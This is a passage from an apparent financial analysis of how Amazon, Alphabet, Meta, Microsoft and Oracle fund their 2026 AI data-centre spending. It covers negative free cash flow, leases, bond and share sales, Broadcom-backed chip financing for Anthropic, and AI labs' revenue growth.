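FactSet (2026), a financial data company, attributes part of the increase in spending to higher component prices rather than more equipment, especially for memory chips, which are scarce because AI processors need so many of them. The rest of the increase reflects a decision to build as fast as possible. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient but that the opportunity did not allow it.

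### Shareholders lost their buybacks first

For years these companies used much of their spare cash to buy back their own shares from investors. The five cut these buybacks by 83%, from $81.8 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $13.6 billion in the same months of 2026. This saved about $68 billion, equal to a little over two-fifths of the fall in free cash flow. Nearly all of the cut came from Alphabet and Meta, which bought back $66.5 billion of shares in the earlier period and none in the later one.

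Dividends, which investors treat as a commitment, rose from $33.9 billion to $37 billion. The companies paid out $50.6 billion while their free cash flow was negative, so the money came from reserves, borrowing or share sales.

Buybacks also offset the shares that technology companies give their staff as pay. Alphabet's share-based pay came to $8.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. This pay uses no cash, so the company's operating cash flow is higher than if it paid those wages in money, but existing shareholders end up owning a smaller part of the company. Alphabet's buybacks had more than made up for this, cutting its share count by 9.5% between the end of 2020 and 2025. That reduction alone raised earnings per share by roughly 2% a year, according to the bank ING, whose figures Murugaboopathy quotes.

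### The latest quarter, company by company

The table covers July to September 2026, except for Oracle, whose quarter ran from June to August. Microsoft's total comes from CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*.

| Company | Operating cash flow, $ billion | Capital spending, $ billion | Free cash flow, $ billion | Share of spending that operations did not cover |
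|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 42.4 | 75.9 | −33.5 | 44% |
| Alphabet | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 | 18% |
| Meta | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 | 6% |
| Microsoft | – | – | +18.6 | none |
| Oracle | about 23 | 28.5 | −5.4 | 19% |

Together the five fell about $31.5 billion short, more than twice their deficit for the whole nine months. They must therefore have had a combined surplus in the first half of the year and moved into deficit quickly.

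**Amazon** had by far the largest deficit. Its free cash flow over the previous twelve months fell from $1.2 billion in March 2026 to minus $7.6 billion in June and minus $42.4 billion in September. About four-fifths of the September deficit came from a single quarter.

Part of that quarter's deficit may be due to timing. Amazon's capital spending was about $20 billion above analysts' estimates, according to CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026), but the company kept its full-year forecast at about $220 billion. By Fitzgerald's totals, it had spent about $179 billion by the end of September, including finance leases. Staying within the forecast would leave perhaps $40–50 billion for the last quarter, well below the third quarter's $75.9 billion. Amazon also collects a lot of cash during the holiday season, so its free cash flow could briefly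 turn positive again. In most large countries it moved its Prime Day sale from the third quarter to the second this year, which probably shifted some cash out of the third quarter.

**Alphabet** is the clearest case of AI spending combining with other causes to reduce free cash flow. Its capital spending rose by $27.4 billion from a year earlier, accounting for more than four-fifths of the fall. A $6.1 billion drop in operating cash flow accounted for the rest.

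Alphabet's operating cash flow fell even though its operating income rose 30%. The main reason was working capital, the money tied up in things like inventory and unpaid customer bills. It absorbed $17.4 billion in the quarter, after contributing $3.8 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Alphabet also paid $5.2 billion for a 2018 European Commission fine, as IBTimes UK reported, and spent $3.2 billion on inventory. Without those two payments, free cash flow would have been about minus $0.6 billion.

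The fine will not recur, but Alphabet may keep spending cash on inventory. Its inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September 2026, and the company linked the latest increase to sales of its TPU chips to outside customers. Alphabet should recover that money when it delivers the chips, but it will need to hold more stock if TPU sales keep growing. The capital spending figure does not include this AI spending.

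Alphabet's free cash flow is likely to be negative in the fourth quarter too. The company has to spend another $63–73 billion to reach its spending forecast for 2026. Its operating cash flow in the last quarter of 2025 was about $52 billion. If that grows by 13%, as it did over the first nine months of 2026, free cash flow will be between minus $4 billion and minus $14 billion.

**Meta** had a shortfall of only $2.1 billion, and its legal settlement with US state attorneys general probably explains little of that. A $9.9 billion charge for the settlement cut Meta's operating margin from about 35% to 20%. But a charge reduces profit when the company accepts that it owes the money, while cash falls only when it pays. Meta will pay up to about $18.6 billion under the agreement, presumably mostly in later quarters. Alphabet's fine had the opposite effect, because the payment came years after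 the ruling.

Meta's forecast also implies spending of $49–59 billion in the fourth quarter. If operating cash flow stays at about half of revenue, as in the third quarter, spending would exceed it by roughly $11–22 billion.

**Microsoft** was the only one of the five whose cash from operations covered both its capital spending and its payments to shareholders. It returned $10.2 billion to shareholders, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026), and had about $8 billion left. Late deliveries kept its total capital spending, including finance leases, about $5 billion below plan. Even if Microsoft had spent that $5 billion entirely in cash, its free cash flow would have been close to $14 billion.

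Oracle (2026) reported record operating cash flow of $23 billion, up 184%, in the first-quarter results it published in September. But customers who paid in advance covered about $11.4 billion of its capital spending, according to CNA's *Oracle tops estimates as AI demand tempers cash-burn fears*. Such payments normally count as operating cash flow. If these did, free cash flow would have been about minus $17 billion without them. Oracle has the cash now, but it must supply the computing power later, when it will receive less cash from those customers.

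### Did the trend predict the deficit?

To estimate when the five companies' cash capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow, Epoch AI fitted a constant growth rate to each, using quarterly figures from their official filings. The figures ran from the second quarter of 2023, after the release of GPT-4, to the first quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow grew by about 23% a year and cash capital spending by about 70%.

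Spending as a share of operating cash flow therefore grew by a factor of 1.70 ÷ 1.23, or about 1.38, each year. At that rate, a share of r reaches 100% after ln(1/r) ÷ ln(1.38) years. A company that spends half of its operating cash flow would reach 100% in a little over two years, and one that spends 80% would take about eight months. Epoch AI estimated that the five companies' combined spending would reach their combined operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

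The crossing date is quite sensitive to how the trend is drawn. Raising the estimate of operating cash flow by 10% delays it by about three and a half months. When Epoch AI started the cash flow trend at different points between early 2022 and mid-2023, the group's date ranged from the second to the fourth quarter of 2026. Adjusting for seasonal swings, which are large because Amazon earns so much cash at the end of the year, delayed the date by about a quarter.

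The group's forecast was right. The forecasts for individual companies did less well:

| Company | Crossing date on Epoch AI's trend | What had happened by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | already crossed | negative |
| Amazon | about mid-2026 | negative over twelve months since the June quarter |
| Alphabet | early 2027 | negative in the June and September quarters |
| Meta | third quarter of 2027 | negative in the September quarter |
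| Microsoft | third quarter of 2028 | positive |

Alphabet was about three quarters early and Meta a full year early. Kataria (2026) had already attributed Alphabet's negative June quarter to AI spending in *Alphabet postQ*, an analysis for S&P Global. Alphabet's capital spending has more than doubled from a year earlier in every quarter it has reported for 2026, while its operating cash flow grew by only 13% over the nine months. Its spending grew faster than the group's trend, and its cash flow grew more slowly.

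A single quarter of negative cash flow proves little, particularly at Meta, which could have had positive cash flow if it had paid one large supplier a few weeks later. Alphabet's record is slightly stronger evidence because it had two such quarters in a row, although the fine and the inventory account for most of the second shortfall. For both companies, spending plans are better evidence than the quarters already reported.

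Epoch AI describes its dates as simple extrapolations. They do not allow for the possibility that the spending will make cash grow faster, which is the reason the companies give for spending.

### How a company can be profitable and short of cash

Amazon had its highest operating margin ever in the same quarter that it spent $33.5 billion more cash than its business brought in. It had so far deducted only part of the cost of its new servers from its profit, because depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over several years.

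A company whose business brings in $15 billion of cash a year and that spends $18 billion a year on servers would have free cash flow of minus $3 billion every year. If the servers last six years, it would record only $3 billion of depreciation in the first year, a sixth of the purchase, and report a profit of $12 billion. In the second year it would have two batches of servers to depreciate, and its profit would fall to $9 billion. By the sixth year, depreciation would equal spending at $18 billion, and the company would report a loss of $3 billion, the same as its free cash flow. To keep its profit at $12 billion, it would have to increase the cash its business brings in by $3 billion each year.

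Depreciation lags even further behind when spending grows quickly. Alphabet's depreciation rose 49% to $8.4 billion in the third quarter, but its capital spending was six times that. If 65% of the quarter's spending went on equipment lasting six years on average, and the rest on buildings lasting 20, it will add about $1.6 billion to quarterly depreciation, nearly a fifth of what Alphabet now reports. Several more quarters of such spending would raise depreciation further.

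Critics, including the investor Michael Burry, argue that AI chips will be useful for three or four years, not the five or six the companies assume. A shorter life would raise depreciation and cut reported profit. It would not change today's free cash flow, because the companies have already paid for the chips, but they would have to buy replacements sooner.

FactSet thinks the evidence so far supports the longer lives. Customers still pay well to rent Nvidia chips that came out three to six years ago, and second-hand prices have held up. But it notes that computing power is scarce now, which supports the price of old chips. The longer lives will be tested when supply catches up with demand.

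Chip life matters more as companies spend more of their money on chips. FactSet estimates that computing equipment will make up about 60% of capital spending in 2026, up from 43% in 2022. At Microsoft, assets with short lives make up about 75% of capital spending, while a year earlier they made up half, according to *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. FactSet puts the five companies' spending on computing equipment in 2026 at $380 billion. Replacing that equipment at the same prices would cost about $63 billion a year if it lasts six years and $127 billion a year if it lasts three.

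Profit can also mislead in the other direction, by overstating how well a business is doing. Amazon (2026) reported net income of $62.6 billion for the June quarter, lifted by $53.4 billion of pre-tax other income that came mainly from its investments in Anthropic. That gain did not pay for any data centres. Operating income is a better guide because it excludes such gains.

### Spending that free cash flow leaves out

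When a company expands using finance leases, its free cash flow does not reflect the full cost, because the company pays little or no cash at the start.

Buying a $10 billion site lowers a company's free cash flow by $10 billion, while taking the same site on a finance lease lowers it by almost nothing that year. American accounting rules class the later repayments of the $10 billion as financing, like loan repayments, so most definitions of free cash flow exclude them. Only the interest reduces operating cash flow. Meta subtracts the repayments too, so its free cash flow figure is slightly stricter than its rivals'.

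This makes Microsoft in particular look better, because it relies on finance leases more than the others do, according to FactSet. In the September quarter, however, its cash payments for equipment grew faster than its total capital spending, partly because finance leases made up a smaller share of the total. Its advantage that quarter therefore did not come from a sudden rise in leasing.

The definition of capital spending matters less at Amazon, where published figures for the quarter are $75.9 billion, $77.3 billion and $78.7 billion. The lowest is probably net of proceeds from equipment sales and government incentives, while the highest includes finance leases.

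The companies have committed to spend far more than they have paid so far. FactSet estimates that the five have about $820 billion of lease commitments that do not yet appear as debts in their accounts, because the leases have not begun. Oracle is the most exposed, with leases that run for 15 to 19 years and total almost three times its planned capital spending for the fiscal year ending in May 2027.

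Alphabet has $152 billion of leases and other obligations that have not begun, and $924 billion of agreements to buy equipment, inventory and energy. These commitments total $1.08 trillion and extend past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). That is more than six years of Alphabet's operating cash flow at the 2026 rate. Some of the money will pay for TPUs that Alphabet sells to other companies rather than for its own data centres.

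### How long could the deficits last?

S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts negative free operating cash flow, a similar measure, at Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX in both 2026 and 2027. The agency, which rates how likely companies are to repay their debts, expects no recovery until 2029. In its models, it generally assumes a turning point in 2028, when revenue grows faster and capital spending grows more slowly.

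The recovery date depends heavily on that assumption. If spending growth slows a year later than assumed, the deficits are likely to be much larger and last longer, because the extra year of growth would build on an already higher level of spending.

Microsoft disagrees with the agency's forecast and expects positive free cash flow for the fiscal year to June 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 3% After-Hours As AI Demand Powers Q1 Cloud Revenue*. Its free cash flow would also stay positive until 2028 on Epoch AI's trend. Microsoft's results for the September quarter support its view. The agency published its forecast in August, before those results, and may count leases differently.

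Analysts are more optimistic about Alphabet than the agency is. They expect its free cash flow to stay negative until the quarter that ends in September 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). But similar forecasts have proved too optimistic. In July, FactSet listed Alphabet and Microsoft as the two companies whose cash flow would stay clearly positive in 2026, yet Alphabet's free cash flow for the first nine months of the year was about minus $4.8 billion.

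Spending forecasts have been too low as well. The July estimates that FactSet collected put the five companies' capital spending at more than $690 billion in fiscal 2026 and more than $900 billion by fiscal 2028. On those estimates, spending would grow about 14% a year, slower than the 23% trend in operating cash flow, and the deficits would soon close. Fitzgerald now expects capital spending at four of the five to total about $1 trillion in 2027.

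If Fitzgerald's forecast is right and Oracle spends another $90 billion, the five companies would spend about $1.09 trillion in 2027. Their operating cash flow is running at about $724 billion a year in 2026. If it grows 23% to 29%, it will reach $890–934 billion in 2027, roughly $150–200 billion less than their spending. This estimate is rough because Fitzgerald's total includes some finance leases and Amazon's best quarter for cash in 2026 is still to come.

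### What the deficit limits

A company with negative free cash flow does not have to stop building. If the five had limited their capital spending in the first nine months of 2026 to the cash their operations brought in, they would have spent $543 billion. That is 97% of what they did spend and nearly twice what they spent a year earlier.

Once a company's spending reaches its operating cash flow, it can increase spending only as fast as that cash flow grows unless it takes outside money. For the group, that is about 23% to 29% a year, but spending doubled in 2026. The companies also have little left to cut from buybacks, the easiest source of extra cash, which totaled only $13.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

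The limit would also affect companies very unevenly, because Microsoft's surplus does not help Amazon. To stay within operating cash flow in the September quarter, Amazon would have had to cut capital spending by 44%, and Meta by only 6%. Meta has less in reserve, though, with $82.5 billion of cash and securities at the end of September. That would cover about four to seven quarters of shortfalls at the rate its spending forecast implies for the end of the year.

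Alphabet had $265.1 billion of cash and securities, about 29 times its September-quarter cash deficit. It still raised $41 billion from bonds and new shares that quarter, more than four times the deficit. For now it seems to be raising money early for spending it has already promised. Those promises also make the deficit harder to reverse, because Alphabet would have to cancel or renegotiate contracts before it could cut spending much.

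## Where does the outside money come from, and who bears the risk?

Companies can raise outside money for data centres by selling bonds or new shares. They can also rent the building or the chips from someone else who borrows the money to buy them. Lenders in these deals often want a supplier with strong credit to cover part of any loss.

### Company bonds

A bond is a loan divided into pieces that investors can buy and resell. The company must pay interest and repay the loan whether or not its data centres make a profit, so its shareholders bear the first losses. Bondholders who keep their bonds until they are repaid lose money only if the company cannot pay, which is unlikely for a company as profitable as Microsoft.

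Until recently the hyperscalers sold few bonds. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together sold $20.1 billion in 2024 and $93.3 billion in 2025, according to figures from the fund manager Vanguard in Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*. By 4 November 2026 they had sold more than $370.7 billion that year, about a fifth of all the bonds sold in the United States by companies with good credit ratings, according to The Standard's *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high*.

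The five companies raised more than five times as much from bond sales as they needed to cover their combined cash deficit and shareholder payments for the first nine months of 2026. Some of the money replaced old debt, and much of the rest probably went into reserves or stakes in other companies. According to FactSet, growth in their total debt, which excludes borrowing that only replaces old debt, equalled 32% of capital spending in the year to mid-2026, up from 9% in fiscal 2024.

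### Why counts of AI debt differ

Other counts cover more borrowers. 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市* (2026), from a Chinese financial news site, adds data centre developers. Binance Research counted AI-related bonds in dollars, according to CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI* (2026). The US Federal Reserve (the Fed) counted all debt tied to "advanced computing", according to Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026). EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) compares the Fed's total with a market estimate.

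| What the count covers | 2025, $ billion | 2026, $ billion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers' bonds (Vanguard) | 93 | 132 by 31 July | Chief Investment Officer |
| Five hyperscalers' bonds (LSEG) | – | 371 by 4 November | The Standard |
| Bonds of hyperscalers and data centre developers | about 60 by late October | 368 by late October | 金融界 |
| AI-related bonds in dollars | about 220 | 419 by mid-October | CryptoPotato |
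| AI-related debt, market estimate | – | 599 | EconoTimes |
| Advanced computing debt (the Fed) | – | over 680 by October | Lichtenberg |

The 2025 figures of 60 and 220 are calculated from published growth rates. For comparison, the Fed counted $130 billion for all of 2023.

The totals differ largely because they count different borrowers. The higher ones include companies with weak credit ratings, which pay more to borrow. The totals also depend on which currencies they cover, because the hyperscalers sell bonds in euros too. The Fed includes bonds that companies sell only to large institutions under a US regulation called Rule 144A, but leaves out private placements, which a borrower sells directly to a few investors, so even $680 billion is incomplete.

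The two counts for the same five companies are harder to reconcile. If both used the same definition, the companies would have sold about $239 billion of bonds in the three months after July, almost twice as much as in the previous seven months. But they had already raised $255 billion from bonds and shares by 10 June, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). Subtracting all of a large share sale that Alphabet had just announced still leaves about $170 billion, more than Vanguard counted through July, so Vanguard's figure probably excludes some bonds, perhaps those in other currencies.

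Hyperscalers sold roughly $90 billion of bonds in 2025 and about $370 billion in the first ten months of 2026. The totals for all AI-related borrowers were at least $220 billion and $680 billion.

Goldman Sachs expects bonds to fund 35% of hyperscalers' capital spending in 2027, or about $380 billion if the five companies spend $1.09 trillion. The bank also expects tech borrowing to reach $1.2 trillion that year, according to The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026). If both forecasts are right, most of that borrowing will be by other companies or in forms other than bonds.

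### Selling new shares

A company never has to repay the money it raises by selling new shares. But existing shareholders then own a smaller part of the company, and both old and new shareholders lose money if the data centres earn too little.

In June 2026 Alphabet announced a plan to raise $80 billion by selling shares, and increased it to $84.75 billion a day later. FactSet calls it the largest share deal ever by a listed company. Of this, $44.75 billion, including $10 billion from the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, was for general purposes such as AI spending. The other $40 billion is an at-the-market programme, in which a company sells shares gradually at the current market price.

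Alphabet set up that programme mainly to cover the tax that employees owe on their share awards. Companies often withhold some of an employee's shares and pay the tax in cash. Selling shares instead leaves that cash available for data centres, so the programme helps pay for building only indirectly. FactSet thinks raising money early also let hyperscalers get ahead of Anthropic and OpenAI, which both plan to sell shares to the public.

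Meta's October 2026 plan would be larger, at up to $97.5 billion, but more than 60% of that is still only an intention, according to Business Standard's *Meta eyes record $97.5 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026).

| Part of Meta's plan | Amount, $ billion | Status in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares at $625 each | 25 | Sold to investors |
| Preferred shares, in units of $50 | 12.5 | Sold to investors |
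| At-the-market programme | up to 60 | Planned for 2027, with timing and terms undecided |

Investors in the preferred shares normally receive a fixed dividend until the shares convert into ordinary ones. Meta also planned to let the banks running the sale buy up to 37.5 million more units, worth about $1.9 billion. It sold the ordinary shares through forward agreements. In a typical forward sale, banks borrow existing shares and sell them to investors, and the company issues new shares and collects the cash later, so Meta may not have received all of the $25 billion yet.

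The combined $37.5 billion would cover cash shortfalls for roughly two to three quarters if they were as large as Meta's spending forecast implies for the end of 2026.

### Leases that have not begun

A hyperscaler can avoid raising the money for a building by signing a long lease with a developer, who then borrows against the promised rent. The hyperscaler owes the rent even if it no longer needs the building, and the developer's lenders are safe as long as it keeps paying.

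At the end of 2025 the five companies had promised $969 billion in future lease payments, according to the credit-rating agency Moody's (*Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk*, 2026). Of this, $662 billion was for leases that had not begun, up from $231 billion a year earlier. Some of these leases will not appear as debts in the companies' accounts for two or three years. Moody's calculates that the leases yet to begin equalled 113% of the companies' existing debt, by its own measure.

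That comparison exaggerates the burden, as Moody's acknowledges, because the lease payments are undiscounted, so a dollar due in 15 years counts the same as a dollar due today. A lease of $100 million a year for 15 years adds $1.5 billion to such a total, but at an interest rate of 5.5%, a company would need only about $1 billion now to make all the payments.

The total can also be too low. Hyperscalers increasingly sign short leases with options to renew, because they do not want to commit to a building for longer than its chips will last. Developers' lenders want more certainty, so the hyperscaler may add a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the difference if it leaves and the building is then worth less than an agreed amount.

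Meta used this arrangement for a campus in Louisiana that belongs to a joint venture. It committed to about $12.3 billion in rent over four years from 2029, with options to renew for up to 20 years. It also guaranteed the value of the campus for the first 16 years, starting at about $28 billion and declining over time. If Meta left after four years, when the guaranteed value had fallen to $24 billion and the campus was worth $14 billion, it would owe $10 billion on top of the rent.

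A company's accounts can leave out both the later rent and the guarantee. American accounting rules count rent after a renewal date only if the company is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's takes to mean more than 70% likely. They require the company to record a payment on the guarantee only if it is "probable". A company that thinks it will probably renew, but isn't reasonably certain, can therefore omit both, even though it is likely to pay one or the other. Meta recorded no liability for its guarantee.

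### Promises worth $3 trillion

The Fed's November 2026 report covered a wider set of commitments by the five hyperscalers, Nvidia and Broadcom, including more than $1 trillion of leases yet to begin and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer must pay even if it does not take the goods. Fed governor Michael Barr expected the same seven companies' recorded debt to exceed $800 billion by the end of the year.

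The commitments are promises to spend, and suppliers and developers can borrow against them. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) recalculated the total from the companies' filings for around the end of June and got $3.18 trillion. Purchase contracts made up $1.93 trillion, leases $1.14 trillion, and guarantees for other companies only $115 billion, about 4%.

Some of the $3.18 trillion overlaps. Part of Nvidia's $279 billion in supply contracts is for components of chips that hyperscalers have promised to buy, so the same equipment can be counted twice. In Louisiana, the rent and the guarantee are for the same buildings.

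The total has probably grown since June. Alphabet's purchase contracts were $707 billion in that count and $924 billion at the end of September, although the two figures may cover slightly different things. Business Standard put Meta's commitments at about $825 billion in late October. By then, Alphabet and Meta had together promised about $1.9 trillion, including leases.

### How Anthropic financed its chips

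AI XPV Platform, which leases TPUs to Anthropic, is a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company created for one transaction. It holds both the racks of chips and the debt, so if Anthropic fails, the SPV's lenders can claim the racks without competing with Anthropic's creditors.

Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the $34.5 billion of loans, with another investment firm, Blackstone, and several global banks taking part. Large private lenders of this kind, which raise money from insurers and other institutions, are known as private credit. Epoch AI describes how they divided the debt into three tranches, or layers with different rights to repayment:

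| Tranche | Amount, $ billion | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Covered by Broadcom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6 | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | before B | yes |
| A2 | 24 | 5.75% | before B | yes |
| B | 4.5 | 8.5% | last | no |

If A1 pays about the same rate as A2, the average rate is about 6.1%. Repaying the full $34.5 billion in equal monthly amounts over five years would then cost about $670 million a month, or $8 billion a year. That is nearly all of Anthropic's annualised revenue when it announced its building plans, but only about a sixth of its annualised revenue in May 2026, which had passed $47 billion.

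### What happens if Anthropic stops paying

The SPV would lose its only income and could not pay its lenders. Broadcom could then take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Taking over would make sense if Broadcom could find another lab to use the chips.

If it chose a sale, the proceeds would go first to the A1 and A2 lenders, who together are owed $30 billion. Broadcom would pay them any shortfall, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. The B lenders would receive only what was left after A1 and A2 were repaid in full. The examples below assume that the whole $34.5 billion is outstanding and ignore interest and fees.

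| Racks sell for, $ billion | Broadcom pays | A1 and A2 lenders lose | B lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 15 | 15 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 29 | 1 | 4.5 |

The full amount will probably never be owed at once. The lenders expect to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027, by which time Anthropic should have started repaying. Broadcom's possible loss therefore rises as the racks arrive and falls as Anthropic pays.

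Broadcom is most likely to have to pay if demand for AI collapses. Second-hand chips would then be cheap, other labs would not want the lease, and Broadcom's own sales would be falling. The lenders have in effect swapped the risk that Anthropic fails for the much smaller risk that Anthropic and Broadcom fail together.

### How much is Broadcom's promise worth?

The A2 lenders accept 2.75 percentage points less interest than the B lenders, partly because of Broadcom's promise and partly because they would be repaid first. Without the promise, being repaid first would still lead them to accept less than the B lenders' 8.5%, perhaps 7.25%. In that case the promise would be worth 1.5 points and being repaid first would be worth 1.25. The true split is unknown because nobody sold an A2 loan without the promise, but the promise cannot be worth more than 2.75 points, or $660 million a year on $24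 billion.

This limit applies only to the interest rate. Without Broadcom, investors might have refused to lend a young company anything like $30 billion at any reasonable rate. The B tranche does show, as Epoch AI argues, that investors will lend against Anthropic's own promise to pay, but it made up 13% of the money and carried the highest rate.

Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same structure to finance more than 20 GW of chips for frontier labs by the end of 2028. At about $34.5 billion per gigawatt, 20 GW would require around $690 billion. If Broadcom covered the same share as in the first deal, it would have to promise about $580 billion, less whatever the labs had already repaid. Lenders could rely much less on a promise of that size, so other companies would probably have to share it.

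Vossos reports in *AI issuers upend debt market safety valve as borrowing costs rise* that Broadcom has begun gathering $60 billion of chip financing for Anthropic and others, and is planning a deal for OpenAI. SpaceX has arranged for an Apollo affiliate to buy chips and servers and lease them to SpaceX, with total principal payments of about $40 billion.

### Google's support for the buildings

The loans for Anthropic's five data centres work in a similar way, with Google in Broadcom's place. For example, the project company for Lake Mariner, a 378 MW site developed by TeraWulf, borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75%. Fluidstack, the cloud company that rents the buildings for Anthropic, has a ten-year lease with options to extend it twice by five years.

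If Anthropic stopped paying, Fluidstack would still owe the rent. If Fluidstack could not pay either, Google could cover the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment towards the project's debt. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares.

Google's support for each building starts only when that building's lease begins. Until then, the lenders depend on TeraWulf, which has promised to fund completion. Epoch AI thinks this construction risk, along with the limits on Google's promise, helps explain the 7.75% interest rate. If costs run over, TeraWulf's shareholders lose first, but lenders could also lose if TeraWulf ran out of money before finishing.

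Alphabet, Google's parent company, had given $43.8 billion of credit support to data centre financing companies by the end of June, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Alphabet may have more to lose than its guarantees, because it has invested in Anthropic, which it also supplies with computing power.

### Who holds the riskier debt?

According to the Fed, high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private credit funds hold the riskier parts of the debt behind these leases. People with life insurance or savings in such funds therefore bear some of the risk. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the industry, although that figure includes loans to utilities and very safe technology companies. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that the Fed still considers the banking system sound.

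Guarantees could make the system safer, because Alphabet or Broadcom can absorb losses that would bankrupt a developer. The guarantees also mean that the large companies' exposure may be "substantially larger" than their accounts suggest, according to the Fed (Schroeder, 2026, *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*). The Bank of England puts hyperscalers' total possible exposure at just over $4 trillion, close to the sum of the Fed's figures for commitments ($3 trillion) and debt ($800 billion).

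Barr is less worried about direct losses, because debt still pays for a limited part of the boom. In a speech quoted by Richter (2026) in *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability*, he was more concerned that hedge funds, which trade with borrowed money, might have to sell quickly if AI shares fell. He also warned that investors who cannot tell where the risk lies might sell everything connected with AI.

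### Are suppliers paying for their own sales?

Chip makers also invest directly in their customers. Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of shares in an AI lab, and the lab spends the money on chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and gets its cash back, but in effect it has exchanged chips that cost it $4 billion for shares in the lab. If the lab fails, the shares are worthless and the sales will not recur.

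Hyperscalers and chip makers have invested more than $100 billion in AI labs and cloud start-ups, according to Barr. Critics call this circular financing and compare it with the dot-com boom, when some companies invested in start-ups that then bought their products. In October 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy $3 billion of Meta's new shares, after Nvidia, AMD (a rival chip maker) and Broadcom had together expressed interest in buying up to $5 billion.

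The Meta purchases are a weak example. The three suppliers were to pay the same price as other investors, according to *Meta, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). $5 billion would cover about two weeks of Meta's planned spending for 2026, and Meta's reserves were large enough to buy the chips without the suppliers' help.

In February, AMD gave Meta the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a penny each, in stages as Meta buys AMD's chips. AMD's shareholders are in effect paying for a discount that the chips' invoice price does not include.

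Smaller customers depend much more on their suppliers. Nvidia promised to buy up to $6.3 billion of computing capacity from CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, if nobody else buys it. In August Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion of obligations connected with OpenAI's use of the SB Energy campus in Ohio. Adding that guarantee to the $115 billion that Cape Fear Advisors counted would almost double the total. Nvidia would have to pay only if the tenant became insolvent or failed to pay what it owed. The guarantee takes effect as the leases begin and shrinks over 20 years.

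The main reply is that AI chips are still scarce. If CoreWeave could not buy Nvidia's chips, another customer probably would, so Nvidia does not need to pay for demand. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued that AI labs need tens of billions of dollars to get started. Nvidia has the cash to give them time to do so.

Paulo Carvão of the Harvard Kennedy School argues that Nvidia's close ties to its customers make it harder to judge whether demand will last, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia's web of AI bets*. If demand disappointed, he expects chip makers, builders and lenders to suffer at the same time. He accepts that supply still limits the market and sees nothing wrong in principle with Nvidia helping its customers.

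The shortage is a good answer for now. It explains why Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, but not whether the buyers will ever earn enough to pay for them. Barr argues that the boom will pay off only if the smaller companies eventually replace their suppliers' money with revenue from customers.

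## Is AI revenue growing fast enough to pay for the building?

Borrowing can pay for data centres until revenue catches up, but if revenue doesn't grow enough to cover the repayments, the debt keeps growing. Suppose a lab owes $8 billion a year for five years on its chips, roughly what the chips in Anthropic's deal with Broadcom cost. If the chips bring in $10 billion a year after other costs, the lab can make its payments and keep $2 billion. If they bring in $6 billion, it has to borrow the missing $2 billion every year. At 6% interest, it would owe about $11 billion after five years, and it would also need new chips.

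The money has to come from the people and companies that use AI, or from advertisers. Cloud companies also earn revenue from the labs that rent their chips, but adding that to the labs' own sales would count the same dollars twice.

### What the labs earn

Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. It was about $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion a month later, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*.

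OpenAI had passed $25 billion by February and reached about $50 billion in September. It was still at $50 billion at the end of November, about 20% below its internal target, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. People familiar with the company blamed much of the stall on a slow start for its newest model, GPT-6.2. In October OpenAI had told investors to expect $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

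The Anthropic figures below come from its prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, as summarised in Sacra's *Anthropic*. The OpenAI figures come from an investor presentation described in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

| July–September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, $ billion | 16.96 | 10 |
| Growth from the previous quarter | 47% | about 50% |
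| Operating loss, $ billion | 0.6 | 10.9 |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |

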